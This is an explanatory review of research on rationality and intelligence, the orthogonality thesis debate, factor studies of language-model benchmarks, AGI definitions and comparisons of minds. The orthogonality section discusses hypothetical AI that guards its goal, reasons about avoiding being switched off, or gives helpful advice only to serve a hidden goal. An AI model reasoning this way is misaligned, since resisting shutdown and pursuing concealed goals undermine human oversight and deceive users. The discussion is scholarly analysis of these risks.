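If a die has four red faces and two green ones, someone who always predicts red will be right two-thirds of the time. Many people instead predict red on about two-thirds of the rolls and green on the rest, which is called probability matching. They are right on only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the rolls, or 56 per cent.

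Myside bias has especially little to do with intelligence. Stanovich and West told one group of American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash, and 78 per cent of them thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Students in the upper half of the sample for intelligence were as biased as those in the lower half.

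Intelligence seems to help mainly when something prompts people to be careful. The students each read about only one car, so nothing prompted them to ask what they would have thought about the other. In experiments on belief bias, by contrast, the instructions often tell people to ignore whether the conclusion is true, and Evans and Stanovich report that people of higher ability suppress the bias only when they get such instructions. People rarely get them in everyday life. For example, a voter reading about a scandal in his own party is rarely asked to imagine that the other party was involved.

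In Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich says that people with greater cognitive ability were no less prone to the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself.

These studies mostly tested university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, which makes correlations smaller. Even so, not all the correlations were close to zero, and Stanovich and West give a range of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for questions about probability and scientific reasoning.

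### How much is left for a separate concept

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published *The Rationality Quotient*, which introduced a 20-part rationality test. Scores on the whole test correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short set of cognitive tests of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. That correlation is much higher than one would expect between two things that are supposed to be very different.

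In a review of the book, the psychologist Ritchie (2017) uses this figure to argue that IQ tests can't be missing rationality altogether. He writes that rationality and IQ-type tests share over two-thirds of their variance, but the correct share is about 48%, the square of 0.695. His argument doesn't depend on this error. If a quick set of verbal questions accounts for nearly half the variance in rationality scores, a full IQ test would probably account for more. He also criticises the book for not checking whether the new test predicts anything that IQ doesn't, because without that check, psychologists may be giving a new name to something they already measure.

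Ritchie accepts that clever people can still do foolish things, and mentions Arthur Conan Doyle's investigations of fairies. With a correlation of 0.695, about a quarter of people who score above average on the cognitive tests would score below average on the rationality test, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, looked for a part of rationality that intelligence doesn't explain. They gave 331 people ten tests of fluid intelligence, memory and attention, and four of rationality. People who did better on the other rationality tests tended to do worse on the one involving base rates, so the researchers excluded it. The ability reflected in the remaining three correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence after correction for measurement error, which means the two shared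 about 29 per cent of their variance.

The three tests still had something in common after Burgoyne and colleagues removed the effect of general intelligence. This counts against Ritchie's view, but not very strongly, because there were only three tests and their question formats were similar. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite a 2007 study that did the kind of check Ritchie asked for, using a different rationality test. In that study, a test of decision-making predicted bad outcomes in people's lives even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

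It is less clear that the reflective mind accounts for what was left over. In another study they cite, measures of thinking dispositions explained only 3 per cent of the differences in rationality after the researchers controlled for university entrance scores. Knowledge of probability and control of attention could each explain part of the rest. Rationality is therefore partly separate from what IQ tests measure, but the two overlap a great deal, and the amount of overlap depends on which mistakes the rationality test includes. A test with only questions like the one about the two cars might show almost no overlap.

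### Putting the questions to a machine

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human biases along with human knowledge. The famous puzzles are a poor test of this, because a model may remember the answers. A better test would put the same trap in an unfamiliar story. For example, a factory alarm might go off for every cracked part and for 5 per cent of sound ones, with the number of cracked parts mentioned only in passing, among irrelevant details about the staff canteen.

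Models are easier to test than people for biases like the one about the cars. A psychologist can't ask one student about both cars without giving away the point of the experiment, so she has to compare two groups. But she can ask the same model about the German car in one conversation and the Ford in another, if it keeps no memory between them. If its answers differ consistently over many such pairs, the model is biased. A high score in mathematics wouldn't rule this out, because the instructions there make it obvious that the model has to reason carefully.

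### What the AI definition already includes

Stanovich's complaint is about intelligence as IQ tests measure it. Intelligence in the AI researchers' sense already includes instrumental rationality, because an agent that regularly chooses badly will fail to reach its goals. It includes most of epistemic rationality for the same reason. A doctor who misreads test results will treat the wrong patients, however much medicine she knows. Prediction and steering, the two kinds of work Yudkowsky and Soares describe, correspond fairly closely to epistemic and instrumental rationality.

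The definition also includes things that rationality doesn't require. A farmer with a poor memory and an out-of-date almanac may make the best possible use of what he knows and still lose his crop. He is perfectly rational, but a neighbour who can learn more about the weather will reach the same goal more often.

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether the inclination to think is part of it. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, someone who could have solved the bat-and-ball puzzle but didn't bother is no less intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's, a machine that could check its answers but never does is less intelligent for it. Legg and Hutter's definition is more useful for judging what a machine will do.

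Neither form of rationality specifies which goals an agent should have. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) links this point to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of "intelligence"

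Some philosophers think the usual argument that AI threatens humanity depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they seem to imply that such an AI might wipe out humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal.

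They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching any given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through doesn't prove its conclusion. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that there are no dark feathers.

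The argument runs into trouble whichever meaning it uses throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the machine might be no more dangerous than a superhuman chess program, which has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that it needs electricity and that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work this out could not also work out that some goals are better than others. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and find the line between such thoughts arbitrary.

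They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to an army general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so her decision is still about means. The example would support their argument better if she began to doubt whether her side deserved to win.

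### Why a machine might keep its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but thinks the machine would rarely have a reason to change that goal.

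Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present goal. But suppose, for example, that a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and offered to maintain a huge number of them if it did. The first machine would then switch, because switching would result in more paperclips.

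Häggström and two colleagues discuss more cases of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The cases count against a strong version of the thesis, in which any intelligence can keep any goal in any environment. They don't count against the weaker claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment.

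In discussing the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from believing it. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than a fool to believe it. The program will correctly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, if "better" means "leads to more victories at Go". If the word means "causes less suffering", the program can accept the claim and still not care.

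This answers the objection that the line is arbitrary. A program whose goal is to win has a reason to think about its power supply, because it would lose games without power. It has no such reason to keep promises, unless people's trust would help it win. The same notion of intelligence can therefore be used in both premises, as long as the machine has a stable final goal.

Häggström admits that assuming a stable goal makes part of his reasoning circular. It would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, the moral truth might not favour humanity's survival. Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motivation to do it, and say that this possibility would need its own defence. They concede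 that they may have made a mistake, and that instrumental AI could do great damage without being superintelligent.

A different objection is that real minds don't acquire their abilities and goals separately. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This argument is plausible for animals but weaker for machines, which need neither food nor company. It also doesn't show that a machine's values would be good.

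The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The definition of intelligence can't settle whether developers are likely to build a clever machine with a terrible goal, because that depends on how they train it.

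### Wisdom about goals

Much of what people call wisdom about goals is skill at predicting and planning. A lawyer who expects a partnership to make her happy may be wrong, and a wise friend who warns her is making a better prediction. If she wants both to travel and to see her children every evening, she has to work out which matters more to her and what she could give up without much regret. That is a problem about how to get what she cares about most. A machine better than people at reaching goals could be better at all of this.

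It is harder to say whether anyone can be skilled at choosing what to care about. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, follows the philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. On this view, a man who cares only about paperclips has made no mistake that more intelligence would correct, and calling him unwise means only that his goals are bad or strange by other people's standards. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself shows people what is right and moves them to do it. If he was right, minds can be better or worse at choosing good goals, and a superintelligence should excel at it.

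Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so the usual AI definition of intelligence is safest if it leaves out the choice of final goals. A machine much more intelligent than humans in that sense could advise the lawyer on whether to take the partnership more reliably than her oldest friend could. But it might give her good advice only because satisfied clients help it achieve an unrelated goal, such as selling more paperclips.

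## Uneven abilities in AI systems

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers check whether the same is true of AI systems by running a factor analysis on many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In this analysis, models take the place of people and benchmarks the place of mental tests.

Test results from different AI models, though, are less independent than results from different people. A psychologist can test several hundred people who grew up separately. AI developers often release one model in several sizes, and anyone can download an open model, retrain it slightly and publish it under a new name. Counting every version separately makes the sample look larger than it is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models appear in sequence, each meant to improve on the last, and that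 they learn from much the same text. Developers also know which benchmarks their models will be tested on.

### The first factor studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, from summarising news articles to school mathematics. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people. They found three factors that together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in scores, and called them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

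Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better but predict text less well. A change that improves one ability might therefore damage another. However, the three factors fitted the data poorly, and many of the 29 models were different sizes of the same few designs.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with at most 50 per cent in typical human studies. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

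The correlations are so high partly because models don't get tired. Researchers can give them thousands of questions, and longer tests produce less noisy scores. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. None involved spatial reasoning, and the scores in European and American history correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement.

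The *ADELE technical blog* takes the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one as a sign that researchers are using factor analysis without meeting its preconditions. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most aspects of intelligence. Psychologists spent decades assembling such tests for people, and AI systems may need different ones, just as children need different tests from adults.

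### Newer models, same pattern

Studies from 2026 still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) looked at ten widely used benchmarks and concluded that many of them measure the same thing. Krakauer found an even stronger factor with five benchmarks, two of which tested mathematics and the others programming, science and general knowledge.

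| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

A few similar tests will nearly always produce a stronger factor than many varied ones, so Krakauer's 90 per cent doesn't mean that models have become more general since 2023. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader collection of tests, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. The largest component accounted for about half the variance in scores, roughly what psychologists find in people.

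### Size, training data and date

A common factor can appear even if no model has a general ability. Suppose developers release two models a year, one designed for chemistry and one for programming, and both kinds of training improve over time.

| Model | Year | Chemistry score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
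| E | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at chemistry is worse at programming. Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.83, because later models are better at both. Real comparisons can cover much longer periods. One measure from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and the newest of those would score higher than the oldest on almost any test.

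Krakauer therefore estimated how much scores rose with release date and analysed what was left. The general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date explains part of the pattern but not most of it.

A common factor could also come from model size, meaning the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factors in earlier studies mostly reflected size. Across 19 reasoning and language tasks, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

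Kearns also found that one dominant factor became two of similar importance when his statistical model included size. But in that analysis he also stretched the score scale near its top and bottom, where it is harder for AI models to gain points. Stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same two factors. The split therefore seems to come from the stretching, and is poor evidence that size had created the dominant factor.

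Shared training data is harder to rule out. A model trained on more of the internet will do better at both law and medicine, even if the two subjects require no common skill. Its training data may also include more of the test questions. To separate these effects, researchers would need many models trained on deliberately different material, and developers have little reason to build them.

A factor that reflects model size could still matter, because if larger models are better at law, chemistry and programming, making models larger is one way to improve all three. The correlations that remain after removing the effect of size suggest that, of two equally large models, the one that is better at chemistry will usually be better at programming too.

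Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since developers began releasing models that reason step by step. It accounted for only 64 per cent of the variance in his latest group of models, but that group contained four models, and he calls his conclusions provisional. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialisation. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, the parts of the scores it doesn't explain must nearly cancel out, so their correlations would average about −0.25 even without specialisation.

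### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the assumption that one number can describe how capable a model is. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. A plain average wouldn't work, because older models have no scores on the newer benchmarks and recent models get nearly everything right on the old ones.

Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams:

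$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores it has collected, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

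On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is at 167. Two benchmarks show what the distance means. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula then predicts these scores:

| Model | Index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
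| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 85% | 99% |

The index has no natural unit, so its scores do not mean that Astra is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 100 and 200, the same data would have given very different numbers. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch accepts that this may make some models look more capable than they are.

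A single index is useful for tracking AI progress because the scores it predicts are usually close to the actual ones. It works much less well for comparing machines with people. Most people find the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy but would do little better than guess on graduate-level chemistry questions, and many language models have shown the opposite pattern. A single index can't account for both results, because the average person would have to rank above those models to explain the first and below them to explain the second.

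### Ten abilities scored separately

An AI system has an uneven profile, often called "jagged", when some of its abilities are far above the human level and others are far below it. Seeing such a profile requires a separate score for each ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) provides these scores by adapting the layered model of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, so a total of 100 would count as general intelligence.

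| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person with that profile could help a colleague with a difficult calculation in the morning and have forgotten meeting them by the afternoon. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models are much stronger in many of these areas, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on the 2025 scores. It also notes that the ten abilities omit six physical or sensory abilities that are in the human model,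 such as smell, touch and movement. Including them would have made the profile of a model without a body even more uneven.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. If speed and memory storage are each worth 10 points, a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage still gets 9 points, so its speed partly makes up for its inability to retain anything. Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Developers can work around the missing memory by giving a model a very long text to read or a database to search, but Reynolds regards this as faking a lasting memory.

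The choice of weights greatly affects the score. GPT-5 would score 67 if mathematics counted for 20 points and storing memories for none, and 47 if those weights were swapped.

Even with different weights, an average lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that takes balance into account. A simple example is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. A system that scored 57 per cent on every ability would still get 57 per cent, while GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a system with so many other abilities, but it suits tasks that require every ability.

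Another approach is not to combine the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring a machine to match an educated adult on every ability in the profile. By that standard, GPT-5 fails regardless of its total score.

Whichever method we choose, the ten scores stop at the level of an educated adult, so, like the ARC-AGI-3 score, they can show where a machine falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them.

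### Solving problems and doing research

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest collection of research-level mathematics problems, shows how far ahead machines can be. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. According to OpenAI, the same model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer.

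We can't conclude from those percentages alone that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because test writers decide how hard to make their tests. Comparing each score with what people achieve would be more informative. Astra's mathematics result is far beyond what almost anyone could do, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks on the computer test unfinished.

Research is another area where high benchmark scores can mislead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they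 would have graded NeurIPS submissions.

The two agents did all the engineering without help, wrote the software, ran the experiments and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half its budget on the model.

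The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, when a good researcher might have started again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question, but Kirgis and colleagues chose them as graders because they had spent months on the subject and could judge the work in detail. Anonymous review is less dependable than it sounds. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI-written papers have passed anonymous review, including one at a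 main conference in 2025, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra, so it would also be unfair to compare its mathematics score directly with these rejections. It is better to compare the abilities of the agent they did test, which was good enough at engineering but not at judging what its results were worth. Its judgment fell short relative to experts who had worked on the question for months. Most well-educated adults could not have done the engineering or written an acceptable paper.

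One likely reason for the gap is that a program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem. Developers can have a model attempt similar problems many times and train it on the successful attempts. A researcher has to decide which experiment would settle a question, and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as how fast a small language model trains, but those agents did not have to decide whether the score was worth improving.

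### How often a model succeeds

The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, the horizon at a 50 per cent chance of success was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

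Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is 80 per cent rather than 50 per cent. In METR's first study of horizons, in 2025, they were roughly a fifth as long. If that ratio still held, a model that completed 16-hour tasks 50 per cent of the time would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about three hours.

How much reliability matters depends on the work. If a mathematician can check proofs automatically, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because five independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof 97 per cent of the time. An accountant who asks a model to pay a hundred suppliers can't rely on repeated attempts, because she would have to find the mistaken payments and get the money back. Reliability also matters more as jobs get longer. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a ten-step job without a mistake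 only about 11 per cent of the time.

Reliability is a separate dimension if models can differ in it while matching in other ways. Suppose two models both complete one-hour tasks half the time, so they have the same 50 per cent horizon. The first completes half-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but the second reaches that rate only on six-minute tasks. Most employers would much rather have the first. The Epoch index can't represent this difference, because its formula has a slope for each benchmark but not for each model.

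The two horizons have tended to grow together, so reliability seems to be part of the general improvement in AI models. However, a model's performance on hard tasks is a poor guide to how often it will fail at easier ones.

### Whether the gaps will close

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common trend. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

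After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a small sign of the contingent world. A second, weaker component separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, so it could be partly noise.

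In a deep world, weak abilities should improve as a by-product of general progress, so a developer could wait for a model's research judgement to catch up with its engineering skill. In a contingent world, somebody has to work on each weakness separately, and weaknesses that are hard to measure or unprofitable to fix could last for years.

The results so far don't fit either world neatly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 points, while the score for storing memories stayed at 0. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from almost zero to well over 50% within six months, though developers may have trained them on similar games. A forecaster can reasonably expect the next model to be better at most things, but can't reliably predict from these results which weaknesses it will still have.

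Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they could not have practised, to see whether the most capable models overall also do best on it. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data.

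## Whether minds with different strengths can be ranked

If one mind is far better at mathematics and another is far better at remembering what happened yesterday, it isn't obvious which of them is more intelligent. Kelly thinks the question has no answer. His 2017 essay on The Technium sets out five "heresies" against the belief in superhuman AI, and the first is that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has more than one dimension. The argument goes like this:

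1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence and long-term memory, and a mind can have a lot of one and little of another.
2. No single measure puts minds in order. Kelly lists eight animals, among them a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any ranking of them from least to most intelligent. According to him, a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. No human could do that, though squirrels are dim in other ways.
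3. Calling a machine "smarter than humans" therefore tells us nothing. Calculators and search engines already beat people at arithmetic and memory. Future machines will think in ways that don't exist in nature, just as propeller planes fly in a way that no bird does. Kelly would call such machines different from us, not smarter.

The evidence mostly supports the first step. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but only loosely, and an AI system's abilities can be more uneven than any person's.

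Kelly defends the second step partly by appealing to evolution. Every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors, so he counts cockroaches as no less evolved than humans and rejects the old picture of a ladder with fish near the bottom and humans at the top. That is a good reason to give up the ladder of evolution, but it has no bearing on intelligence, because equally evolved species can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

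Kelly's list of animals is better evidence. Few people could say whether an octopus is smarter than a parrot, and there is no agreed way to find out. But an ordering can rank some pairs and leave others unranked, which mathematicians call a partial order. If one city ranks above another only when it is both larger and further north, Edinburgh ranks above Brighton, but Edinburgh and London can't be ranked because London is larger and Edinburgh is further north. The animal examples don't show that humans and machines would also remain unranked however good the machines became, which Kelly's third step requires.

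*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, applies the third step to size. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because nobody can say whether "human-level largeness" means height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so any future machine must be larger by some measures and smaller by others. But an oil tanker is larger than a human by all of them. The parody undermines the step from "many measures" to "meaningless", but it doesn't show that a machine will ever exceed humans on every measure of intelligence, as a tanker does on every measure of size.

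### Being better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He grants for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows. His example is centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder than he is.

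One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. No choice of weights can then rank the dominated mind higher. Suppose mind A scores 7, 5 and 9 on three dimensions and mind B scores 6, 5 and 4. A leads by 1, 0 and 5, so its weighted total can't be lower than B's. In the earlier example of the specialist and the all-rounder, different weights reversed the ranking only because each agent scored higher on at least one dimension.

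Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires a very strong form of dominance. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it as the requirement that the machine far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. That requirement makes sense even if intelligence has a million dimensions. Kelly's own prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" assumes that dominance is meaningful, though he may be right that no machine will achieve it. He compares it with physical work, where machines as a group can outrun and outlift us, but 200 years after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

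A reader who commented on Felten's post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but know less about which skills make up intelligence. This is a serious problem, because dominance depends on which abilities are listed. A machine might beat people on all ten abilities on a list but not on an eleventh that someone adds. Shortening the list doesn't help much, because the weighting problem returns within each item. If "memory" is a single item, someone has to decide how much storing a memory counts compared with retrieving one.

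A claim of dominance can still be meaningful despite this objection, but anyone who makes it has to list the skills being compared. Felten might beat a professional at chatting with the spectators behind centre field, but nobody choosing a team would count that skill. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post that also replies to Kelly, proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the real world, though it says we don't know very well which skills those are.

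*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* points out that each new domain in which machines beat humans makes it harder to argue that the two will always be equal overall. People who argue this say that for every activity at which machines beat us, there will be another at which we beat them. Their argument also depends on weights that Kelly says we don't have, because saying that a win at conversation makes up for a loss at chess means weighing one against the other.

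Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, so there would be no single date on which they became smarter than people.

### A useful bundle of claims

Dominance is a very strict standard, and we often compare people without it. Scott Alexander explains how in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, he means that Tyson could lift heavier weights, grip harder and beat her at boxing and wrestling. One word covers all these claims because they will almost certainly be true or false together.

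The word "stronger" works less well for comparing Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tyson might win a boxing match while Schwarzenegger might lift more, and anyone who insisted that one of them was objectively stronger would be expecting too much of the concept. If arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, Alexander thinks we could fairly stop using the word.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Einstein was smarter than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how machines work. There may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands is 0.76, so the abilities grouped under "intelligence" go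 together about as closely as those grouped under "strength".

The mental abilities that make up intelligence are still only loosely correlated. Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, and Alexander says some professors at the local university probably score higher. He thinks it is right to be surprised both that the world's best chess player didn't do better and that a man selected only for chess scored in the top 1 per cent.

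All of this concerns people, and correlations among people don't carry over to machines. Alexander adds that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, but this is weak evidence because both halves require reading. His better evidence is that GPT-4 beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves. Later studies of many language models also found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

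So "smarter" is a useful word for comparing two people or two language models. It has been less useful for comparing a language model with a person, because knowing that the model is better at mathematics has given us little help in predicting whether it can remember last week's conversation. That comparison has been more like the one between Einstein and Beethoven, but people who predict superintelligence expect it to become more like the one between Tyson and the grandmother.

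### Humans and chimpanzees

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that intelligence is a scalar, a quantity that one number can describe, such as temperature. They don't think of it as a substance that researchers can keep extracting, and they accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. They see no reason why a machine with its own limits and weaknesses couldn't far surpass humans.

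The example is a good one because humans aren't better than chimpanzees at everything. In the experiment with toddlers and apes, the chimpanzees were three times as likely as the children to reach a reward with a stick. Alexander accepts that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, and he expects a future machine to surpass us in the same incomplete sense. We still rank humans higher because of how much our strengths let us do. For example, people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, a kind of power chimpanzees don't have over our cities.

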